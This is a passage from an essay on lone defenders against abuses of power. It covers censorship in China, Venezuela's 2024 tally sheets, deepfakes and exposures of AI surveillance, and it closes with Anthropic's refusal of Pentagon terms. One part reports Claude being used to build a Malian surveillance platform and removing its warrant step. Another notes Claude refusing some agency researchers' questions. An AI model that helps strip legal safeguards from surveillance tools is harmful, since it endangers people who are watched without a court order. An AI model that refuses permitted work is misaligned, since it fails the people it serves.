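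Free access led students to read politically sensitive news only when combined with encouragement, and the effect of the encouragement lasted after the payments stopped. By the end, according to Lantern, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access. Students who had both free access and encouragement became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and more of them planned to leave the country. Lantern reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on an overall measure of knowledge and attitudes.

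Chen and Yang also found that students passed on only a little of what they had learned. They combined this with the low demand for uncensored news in a simple mathematical model, and concluded that China's censorship might survive even if many citizens gained access to an open internet. Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that "we need to tell people where to look."

These results are discouraging for a defender who plans to publish and wait. But they concern ordinary news over 18 months, and a spectacular disclosure might spread much faster than an article in a foreign newspaper. The students were also unusual, since they were able enough to reach a university in the capital and perhaps had more to lose than most people. The four months of quizzes show that interest in the news can grow, so someone who can show people a story repeatedly may create demand that a single publication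 would not.

Chinese censors seem to treat informing people differently from helping them coordinate. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which posts disappeared. Posts that criticised the state or its leaders, even viciously, were no more likely to disappear than others. The censors removed posts that could help people act together, whether or not they were critical. After police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei on 3 April 2011, posts about him multiplied and so did the deletions, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*. King attributed the deletions to the potential for protest.

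In Weingast's terms, such a government lets each group find out about the abuse but stops the groups from telling each other that they intend to resist. Censors might leave a defender's documents about a corrupt mayor online for weeks, then remove the first post that proposes a meeting outside his office. The government also learns from the surviving posts which officials people hate, and it can dismiss one before anyone organises. The dismissal may benefit the town, but it leaves the ruler more secure.

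This censorship required many people. King and colleagues estimated in a 2013 talk that China had about 200,000 government censors and between 20,000 and 50,000 internet police. Models that classify text could now do much of the sorting. Recent models are also much better than older software at telling a complaint from a call to assemble, which is harder than spotting a banned word. If that makes selective censorship cheap enough for smaller states, their citizens may read more criticism than before and still be unable to act on it.

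### Venezuela's tally sheets

On the night of Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the electoral council declared that Nicolás Maduro had won. It never published results by polling station. The opposition had prepared for this. Each voting machine prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. Thousands of volunteers collected the sheets, and within days the opposition had posted copies from more than 80% of the machines on a public website.

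The Associated Press processed sheets from 79% of the machines and counted 6.89 million votes for the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, and 3.13 million for Maduro. The council's final figure for Maduro was about 6.4 million, so González had more votes on an incomplete set of sheets than the government claimed for Maduro in the whole country. Few published proofs of an abuse of power have been as complete or as easy for outsiders to check.

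One person with a laptop and an open model could probably have read the numbers off the images of the sheets, but no single person could have collected the sheets, because they were in about 30,000 different places on one evening. Finding this abuse was therefore close to a summation good, which depends on everyone's combined efforts, and only the publication was a best-shot good, which depends on the most capable contributor.

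Maduro stayed in power. Protests broke out the day after the vote, the security forces arrested more than 2,000 people, and about two dozen people died. The supreme court confirmed the official result in August. A judge issued a warrant for González, who fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Almost everybody knew the truth about the vote, and almost everybody knew that the others knew it, but the opposition lacked soldiers who would refuse orders. Soldiers had guarded the polling stations, so many of them must have known the results before they appeared on the website. The generals were like group B because their jobs and income depended on Maduro, and the published proof did not change that.

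American forces captured Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with President Donald Trump's support. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 she promised elections under a new electoral authority but set no date. Her government had been negotiating a plan with the opposition since August, and the US State Department says she should leave the presidency in 2027 under that plan.

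González, whose victory the sheets document, has still not taken office. RTVE's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026) reports that he and the opposition leader María Corina Machado are calling for a new presidential election in 2027. Machado returned on 25 October after ten months abroad. She thanked Trump and said that his action had opened the way to freedom, as la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) also reports. It is impossible to say how much the sheets contributed to that action. They probably helped to persuade foreign governments that Maduro had no mandate, and they gave the opposition a claim it could keep pressing from exile. But Maduro stayed in power for almost a year and a half after their release.

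### Forgeries and false claims of forgery

Maduro's officials called the sheets forgeries, but that claim was hard to sustain because thousands of witnesses had their own copies, and the government could have refuted the opposition by publishing its own figures. A single recording or leaked memo has no such corroboration, and AI makes a claim of forgery more plausible because anyone can now produce a realistic fake.

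The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty politician gets from dismissing true reports as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched real political scandals, and some also saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. That response raised support for the politician among both opponents and supporters, and did so more than silence or an apology. It worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

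That exception fits what happened in Peru, where a film of a bribe had an effect that newspaper reports had not. But it may no longer favour a defender with a camera, because the surveys took place before convincing video generators were widely available. People who have seen many generated videos may come to doubt recordings as readily as they doubt text.

The effect on a careful viewer can be large even if she isn't fooled by anything. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a minister takes bribes. Suppose also that an apparently genuine video of him doing so would appear in 50% of the cases where he is guilty and, because forgery is difficult, in only 1% of the cases where he is innocent. After she sees such a video, the probability that he is guilty is

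(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 93%

If forgery becomes so easy that a video would appear in 25% of cases where he is innocent, the same video leaves her only 33% sure he is guilty. A second piece of evidence that is four times as likely if he is guilty, such as a bank record a reporter has independently checked, would bring her back to 67%. Fabrication therefore does the most damage to defenders who have only one recording and no one to confirm it, as is often true of those working alone.

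Doubt also weakens common knowledge. A judge may be convinced by the video and still not sign, because she expects some of her colleagues to believe the minister or use his denial as an excuse. The denial can work just by making people unsure of one another. A ruler can add to the confusion by having his staff circulate a clumsy forgery of the real video and then exposing it as fake.

Fabricated evidence can also hurt the defender directly. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos (realistic AI-generated fakes) of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. The videos still influenced viewers who were warned that they were fake, even those who believed the warning. So a government that releases a fake confession by the clerk may damage her credibility even if every newspaper explains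 that it is fake.

A ruler may also leave the disclosure uncensored and bury it under other material. King and colleagues estimated that China had 250,000 to 300,000 people posting in the government's favour, and AI models can now write such posts in any quantity. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that began using AI to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones. The study covers only one site and did not test whether the extra articles kept readers from finding true information. But Chen and Yang's students read little sensitive news even when nobody was trying to distract them, so a government that wants citizens to overlook a report may only need to give them something more entertaining to read.

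Defenders can partly address these problems by publishing the original file with a hash, having several newsrooms examine it before release, and choosing evidence that many people can confirm for themselves, as Venezuela's witnesses could. All of these measures take more than one person and give the ruler time to find out what is coming.

### When one disclosure is enough

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, the crowd is almost identical, but the first person riots alone.

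A lone defender can be decisive in the second crowd. If she acts regardless of what anybody else does, she and the first person make two, which is enough for everyone else to follow in turn. If the next most willing person had needed ten others, nobody would have followed her. However good the evidence is, one disclosure can lead others to act only if the population is already close to acting.

Peru in September 2000 was probably close to the point where one disclosure would lead others to act, since the legislators Montesinos had bought had to wonder who else was on film. Venezuela's voters were close enough to that point to fill the streets after the election, but its generals were not. A defender usually cannot tell how close people are, because those who would turn against a ruler have good reason to hide it. A government that reads private messages may know better than she does what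 it would take for people to act, and can arrest or buy off the few whose example others would follow.

She can influence the kind of response her disclosure calls for. Disclosures have worked best where people could respond safely and separately, as voters did with NTV and investors did with Navalny's blog. Where people have to act together, it helps if the breach is indisputable, if a large audience learns of it at the same time, and if strangers can check the proof without trusting the person who published it. It also helps if the disclosure reveals a threat to the people whose obedience the ruler needs. The clerk's transport orders would probably have little effect if they showed only that the police hold prisoners, which the guards already know, but they might have much more if they showed that three of the prisoners used to be guards.

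## What followed when AI surveillance and censorship were exposed

The disclosures in Peru, Russia and Venezuela concerned bribes, theft and a false election result. Since 2020, reporters and researchers have also exposed several systems that use AI to watch or censor people, and these cases are closer to what the clerk faces. A handful of people, sometimes only one, uncovered each system. What happened next depended mostly on whether someone outside the abuser's control could take something away from him.

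### One reporter and Clearview AI

In November 2019 a researcher who had obtained documents through a public records request tipped off Kashmir Hill, a technology reporter at The New York Times, about a secretive start-up called Clearview AI. According to WHYY's *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy*, the company claimed its app could identify people with 99% accuracy and was already offering it to police departments across the United States. Hill (2020), in *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, reported that the app searched a database of more than three billion images, which Clearview had copied from Facebook, YouTube and many other websites without asking the people in them.

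Clearview noticed the investigation before Hill published. She asked several police officers to run her photograph through the app, and company representatives soon called the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media. A security service with the same tool could find a reporter's sources that way. Unlike a security service, Clearview had no power to arrest anyone, and a large newspaper backed Hill.

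One reporter did most of the work, though she needed the researcher, the officers who talked and her newspaper's lawyers. Open models played no part, but no open language model in 2019 was good enough to help much, so the case is not evidence of how useful one would be now.

More than 40 technology and civil rights organisations soon cited the article in a joint protest, according to Wikipedia's *Clearview AI*. Within days Twitter demanded that Clearview stop copying photos from its site and threatened legal action, according to Wake Forest University's *NYT*, a post for journalism students. New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using the app. A data breach soon afterwards showed that Clearview's customers included many commercial organisations, although the company had claimed to sell only to law enforcement.

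Clearview argued that it collected only public images and had a constitutional right to do so. Police officers credited the app with solving crimes, including the sexual abuse of children. Hill (2021), in *Your Face Is Not Your Own*, accepted that catching abusers was clearly a worthy cause and said the objection was to how the company gathered personal photos.

A year after the article, Clearview was still in business. It had left Canada and said it would stop serving private companies, but Wikipedia's January 2021 entry, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives it 2,400 active users in North America. In February 2021 Canadian regulators concluded that it had broken privacy law and recommended that it delete its images of Canadians. Pixel Envy's *The Facial Recognition Pandora's Box Has Been Opened. Now What?* pointed out that there was no way to know for certain whether it had deleted them.

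The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview in May 2020 under an Illinois law on biometric data. In a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies in the United States and not to give Illinois police access to it for five years. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024, but the company maintains that European privacy law does not apply to it, and the regulators have had trouble collecting.

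Over the same years Clearview grew, and by 2024 it claimed to have more than 50 billion images. In July 2026 the news site 404 Media obtained a leaked list of dozens of surveillance tools available to ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and Techdirt's *404 Media Scores Leaked Document Detailing The Dozens Of Surveillance Tools* (2026) mentions ICE's spending on Clearview. Hill's article probably kept the app away from shops and private individuals, a real achievement for one reporter. It did much less to restrain the police, the customers who could arrest people. Hill later wrote in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition* that the app was not a technological breakthrough, so closing Clearview would not have stopped another company from building a similar app.

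### An Israeli intelligence unit on Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the Israelis intercepted the calls with their own resources, kept them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Nobody has reported that an open model helped the journalists, and it is hard to see how one could have replaced those 11 sources.

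Microsoft had said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of the Israeli military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. Nine days after the Guardian's article, it announced a new review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the storage and AI services that the unit used. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found support for parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft could stop the practice but was badly placed to discover it. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

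Microsoft's response was the fastest and clearest in these cases, but it came too late to stop the surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recorded calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article that exposed the surveillance. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, and neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's questions. The article had alerted the unit as well as the public, and Microsoft did not act until seven weeks later. Outsiders cannot check what a secret unit does with recordings on another company's servers, so they cannot say with confidence whether the surveillance shrank.

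Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups wrote to Microsoft that its business was contributing to grave abuses and asked it to suspend far more than it had. Microsoft objected only to the mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service already prohibited, and left the rest of the relationship alone. Its cybersecurity services to Israel continued, as Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) notes. The Israeli military had denied in August that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

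Some Microsoft employees had been protesting against its Israeli contracts for more than a year before the article, without getting a service switched off. Their protests may have made the company more ready to act, but the published evidence probably prompted the decision, since Microsoft acted soon after the article and Smith credited the reporting.

### The Chinese censorship dataset

In March 2025, TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* described a database of 133,000 pieces of text for a language model that flags content the Chinese government would consider sensitive. One was a complaint about rural poverty, and another was a plea for help against police extorting money from entrepreneurs. Global Voices (2025) reports that the 300-gigabyte dataset sorts content into 38 categories, from culture and sports to controversial political topics.

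A single security researcher, who uses the name NetAskari, had found the files on an unsecured server and shared them with TechCrunch. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of one person being enough to find something. A lone defender with an open model could also have done much of the analysis of such files. If a local model took five seconds per item, it would classify all 133,000 in about eight days.

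The dataset may mean the authorities now want to catch the kind of complaints that King and colleagues found they left online. But a system can flag a complaint without anyone deleting it, and Global Voices thinks the main purpose was to classify content related to public opinion.

The Chinese embassy in Washington told TechCrunch that it opposed "groundless" attacks on China. No other consequence of the disclosure is known. In July 2025 Global Voices still described the exact origin of the files as unknown. The instructions in the files did not include the model's name, so it is unclear whether the model was open. Critics could not sue or sanction an owner they could not identify. Even if they had identified the owner, they would have needed a court or ministry in China to act against the state's own censorship.

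### Geedge Networks and the supply of chips

In September 2025, someone posted about 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the system China uses to censor the internet. Newsrooms and human rights groups in several countries used the documents to show that Geedge had exported its products to Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan.

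The part that concerns AI came out in May 2026. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found from minutes and progress reports that Geedge's researchers were trying to use large language models to combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles, in order to predict what people the state considers harmful would do next, and with whom. Benson and Goldstein, of Vanderbilt University, warn that even a bad predictor could do great damage, because the police would act against harmless people and everybody else would be afraid of resembling them. NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* reports no evidence that Geedge has used the technology.

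According to Benson and Goldstein, a shortage of the chips that run AI models held Geedge back. The United States banned exports of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022 and closed a loophole a year later. The documents from 2024 show researchers discussing their limited supply of chips, then turning to older methods that need less computing. The timing fits Benson and Goldstein's explanation, but the researchers may have had other reasons to prefer an older method, such as better accuracy, and the documents stop in 2024.

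If they are right, a foreign government did slow down an AI surveillance project, but it did so years before the leak and for reasons that had little to do with Geedge, so the exposure didn't cause the slowdown. The exposure did give Benson and Goldstein evidence for asking Washington to keep the controls strict. The Trump administration was instead weakening some of them at the time and promising China a more advanced Nvidia chip, according to *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*, a New York Times report reprinted by Business Standard. Chinese firms placed large orders under the looser rules, but Beijing blocked the orders, partly to promote its own chip industry.

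### A provider exposes its own customers

The other large disclosure of 2026 came from Anthropic, which runs hosted models. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described surveillance work that the company's staff had found in the accounts of people using its model, Claude. Some of these users had links to the Chinese, Iranian or Malian state. In one Chinese religious affairs office, a single operator with an AI assistant was doing work that had once taken many teams of analysts, and producing thousands of investigations a month.

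In Mali, one consultant used Claude in place of an engineering team to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, infer secret meetings from people's movements, and flag anyone who uses encryption or a VPN (a service that hides a user's internet traffic). An AI model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant had Claude remove the step that asked for a warrant, although Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. Mali's government is fighting an insurgency and has ordinary reasons to intercept calls, but Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented its security services abducting or detaining opposition figures and journalists.

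Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which by then was running local models on local computers. Anthropic does not name those models, but they were probably open, since a state agency can download open models freely, though some companies license closed models for customers to run themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that other users had also moved to open models after Anthropic's restrictions became too inconvenient. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells hosted models, but the Malian case supports it.

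Three researchers at or associated with the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital repression, discussed the findings in October. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) called on AI companies to help curb such misuse. They asked for disclosure and notification, better detection and refusal, and the preservation of evidence, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). All the cases they discuss come from Anthropic, and only Anthropic has the account records. China's foreign ministry said that it was not aware of Anthropic's report and that it opposed smears against China, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations* (2026).

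The surveillance company S2T apparently kept selling its products after the press exposed them. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described the products, drawing on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. More than three years later, in June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was being used, by or for S2T, to build a very similar product for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage.

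### Outcomes and intermediaries

The table compares the cases. Only the Clearview article is old enough and well enough documented for a full account of what had changed after a year.

| Case | Who found it | Part played by open models | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, January 2020 | One reporter, after a tip | None | Courts, privacy regulators, websites | After a year, out of Canada but still selling to US police |
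| Unit 8200 on Azure, August 2025 | Three newsrooms with 11 inside sources | None known | Microsoft | After seven weeks, some services cut off, but the calls had apparently already moved |
| Censorship dataset, March 2025 | One researcher, then TechCrunch | Unknown on the censors' side | The Chinese state alone | After four months, origin still unknown |
| Geedge, leaked September 2025 | A leaker, then newsrooms and researchers | None known | The US government, through chip exports | After eight months, the US was loosening its controls |
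| Lakana 360, September 2026 | Anthropic | Probably run the platform | Mali's government, and Anthropic over one account | Consultant banned, platform unaffected |

None of these cases shows that an open model was decisive for the defenders. People learned of the systems through a records request, inside sources, an unsecured server, a leak and a provider's own logs. Open models probably mattered only in Mali, on the government's side.

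Where an exposure had an effect, it came through an institution that already had a rule to apply. The Illinois law dated from 2008, and Microsoft's terms of service banned mass surveillance of civilians before anyone wrote about Unit 8200. The court and the company could act without thousands of citizens joining in or the abuse becoming common knowledge, and Microsoft could switch off a service on its own authority without any risk of prison. This is about the most favourable situation for a lone defender, because she has to persuade only one organisation, which has already said publicly what it will not allow.

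However, each intermediary controls only its own part. Canadian regulators could get Clearview out of Canada, and Microsoft could clear its own servers. If an abuser can go to another supplier, denying him the service becomes a weakest-link good, meaning that it fails if even one capable company is willing to sell. If ten cloud companies had each independently been 90% likely to refuse Unit 8200, the chance that all ten refused would have been only 35%. Suppliers could improve those odds by agreeing in advance to refuse. But an abuser who can do part of his work with a downloaded model doesn't need any AI company's agreement for that part, so the defender has nobody to persuade.

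Open models may therefore help a defender find the proof, but they also weaken the hosted-model provider, one of the few intermediaries that could act on it. How much that weakening matters depends on what else the abuser has to buy. Unit 8200 needed storage for an enormous number of recordings, and Geedge needed chips. Unlike an open model, neither can be downloaded.

### The cases nobody sees

These five cases are a poor sample of AI-enabled abuse because they include only abuses that someone exposed. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of intelligence agencies, mainly British ones, concludes that they do their advanced data processing "almost entirely in secret". Successful exposures are also better remembered than failed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments run 100 abusive programmes, defenders expose ten of them, and exposure ends two.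 Exposure then works 20% of the time, but if people remember both successes and only two of the eight failures, it will seem to work half the time. For a citizen judging how safe she is, the relevant figure is the 2% of all programmes that defenders stopped.

The exposed cases also lean towards careless abusers and fairly open countries. Clearview came to light partly because American public bodies have to answer records requests, and the censorship dataset was found because somebody left a server unprotected. A ministry that secured its servers and did not have to answer records requests would not be in the table. AI may make undetected abuse more common by reducing the number of insiders who could reveal it.

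Investigators could roughly estimate how many surveillance programmes stay hidden by using a method biologists use to count fish. Biologists mark and release some fish, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one group of investigators found 20 programmes, another independently found 15, and three were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. S2T is one such overlap, since Forbidden Stories and Anthropic found it separately. Nobody has compiled the full lists needed for such an estimate. The estimate would also be too low, because conspicuous programmes are more likely to be on both lists.

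Anthropic can see only its own customers' activity, and it says the cases it published are not typical misuse. It learned about Lakana 360 because the consultant wrote the software with Claude. If he had used an open model from the beginning, Anthropic would not have known about the project, so its findings cannot show how often governments build surveillance entirely with open models.

Some of the missing evidence would favour the defenders. A ruler may drop a plan because he fears a leak, or an official may quietly end a programme when a reporter first calls for comment. Both would be successes for a lone defender, but neither would appear in a list of exposures, so we cannot tell from these cases whether such successes are common or very rare.

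The same caution applies to open models. Only three of the cases (Unit 8200, the dataset and Geedge) involve outsiders investigating when good open models existed. If an open model were decisive in one exposure out of five, there would still be a 51% chance of finding no such case among three chosen at random. If it were decisive in half of all exposures, the chance would be about 13%. So the cases are some evidence against the idea that open models are already decisive in most exposures, but hardly any against the idea that they sometimes are. A reporter who used an open model on a disconnected laptop to sort a leak and protect her source might also have good reason not to mention it.

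## Resisting from inside: refusing suppliers, dissident networks and opposition regions

Some defenders can obstruct an abuse themselves, rather than publish proof and leave others to stop it, because the ruler depends on something they provide. A company can refuse to sell him software, police officers can resign, and a regional government can refuse to let him use its officials. One such defender is enough only if the ruler can't do without her. If he can replace her, he loses only the time and money that takes.

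### A supplier that refused

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, to allow "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. The department had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts. The contract terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

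Amodei (2026) explained the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anybody's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. He considered today's AI too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, but did not rule them out permanently. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another provider.

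Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. There is a serious case for Hegseth's position, since Americans elect their president but not the managers of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

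Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in March.

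Anthropic challenged both designations and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. The law firm Steptoe explains the ruling in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the second law covers suppliers without hostile intent. It relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The department feared that a refusal during active operations could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

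Lin had given the refusals less weight. They occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had promptly worked to resolve them. The judges also disagreed about motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the order was issued because Anthropic refused a contract term and had no connection to its public advocacy.

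Anthropic had to defeat both designations, so "the government only had to win once", as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If Anthropic had an independent 50% chance of defeating each, it would have had a 25% chance of escaping both.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the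 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How quickly the department replaced Claude

The court cases determine how far the government may punish a supplier that refuses. Even Lin's ruling left the department free to turn to other suppliers for the uses that were refused, so the cases don't settle whether refusing prevents those uses.

The Pentagon found other suppliers within months. In May it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that newer suppliers got onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, a process that had previously taken 18 months or longer. Vincent's (2026) *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology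 chief, as saying that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. Anthropic's refusal taught the department to keep several suppliers, so the next one to refuse will have less influence.

The change had some drawbacks. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up tools they considered better than the alternatives. Michael said users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Claude also remained in use for a time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

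A single supplier can impose limits on a ruler only if its model is much better than the next one, if switching is very expensive, or if the ruler doesn't much want the forbidden uses. Suppose a model is worth $100 million a month to a ruler, and its supplier forbids uses that would be worth another $20 million a month. The best substitute is worth $90 million a month for the permitted uses, allows the forbidden ones at the same $20 million value, and costs $150 million to install. Over two years, accepting the limits costs the ruler 24 × $20 million = $480 million, while switching costs $150 million + 24 × $10 million = $390 million, so he switches.

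Suppliers who all refuse together are in a much stronger position than one refusing alone, but that has been hard to achieve in this industry. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, from which the current system grew. Other contractors, including Palantir, carried on the work, and Google is now among the companies that have replaced Anthropic.

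Anthropic's refusal influenced others in the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. Several of the companies that signed with the department have said their technology will not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. If those statements are binding, one company's refusal may have had a large effect. But in January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so the statements may only describe what the companies expect.

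The company survived its refusal comfortably. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion. A small firm that sold only to the military would probably have had to give way or close.

### Why open weights remove the veto

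Even while the contract lasted, Anthropic's limits were weaker than the word "veto" suggests. Lin found that they were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically and did not see how the department used Claude. Claude might still have declined some requests because of its training, which was part of what worried the appeals court. Apart from that, Anthropic could object to a use it learned about, refuse to renew the contract and withhold its next model.

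A developer that publishes its weights gives up even these powers. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot cut off someone who ignores the licence. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a chatbot for military use on an early version of Meta's open model Llama. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

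Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open models appeal to governments mainly because a state that holds the weights controls the capability on its own terms, and no supplier can withdraw it by changing its policy. He regards state control over strategic technology as normal and thinks Anthropic was wrong to expect anything else. Someone who fears that the state will abuse the technology can accept his description and draw the opposite conclusion.

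Some of his facts need correcting. The paper is a preprint that covers events only up to 9 March, before the government had filed its full record. He names the second law behind the designation as 41 U.S.C. § 1323, but the court documents cite § 4713. He writes that the government had used the same legal powers against Huawei and Kaspersky, but Congress barred those companies' products mainly through separate provisions of defence authorisation acts. He treats Anthropic's dependence on outside funding as a further reason to exclude it, but Lin found that the government still relied on only one factor unique to Anthropic, a lack of trust. These errors don't undermine his point about weights, but they weaken his claim that the designation was simply the ordinary treatment of a strategic supplier.

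Open-weight models can also defeat a joint refusal by suppliers. Suppose every company in the earlier example refuses, leaving the ruler only an open model as a substitute. Accepting the companies' limits would cost him $480 million over two years. If the open model is worth $60 million a month to him, switching to it would cost $1.11 billion over the same period, so he accepts the limits. If it is worth $88 million a month, switching would cost $438 million, so he switches. The refusal stops working once the open model is worth about $86 million a month, or 86% as much as the best closed one. He might do even better by keeping the closed model for permitted work and using an open one only for what the closed model's supplier forbids. In that case the limits protect people only from abuses that no open model is good enough to carry out.

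The Pentagon's new suppliers already include Nvidia, whose Nemotron models are open, and Reflection AI, a start-up that is developing open models but had not released one when it signed. So an AI company's refusal may matter most in the next few years, while closed models still have a clear lead. Suppliers of chips and data centres will probably keep their influence for longer.

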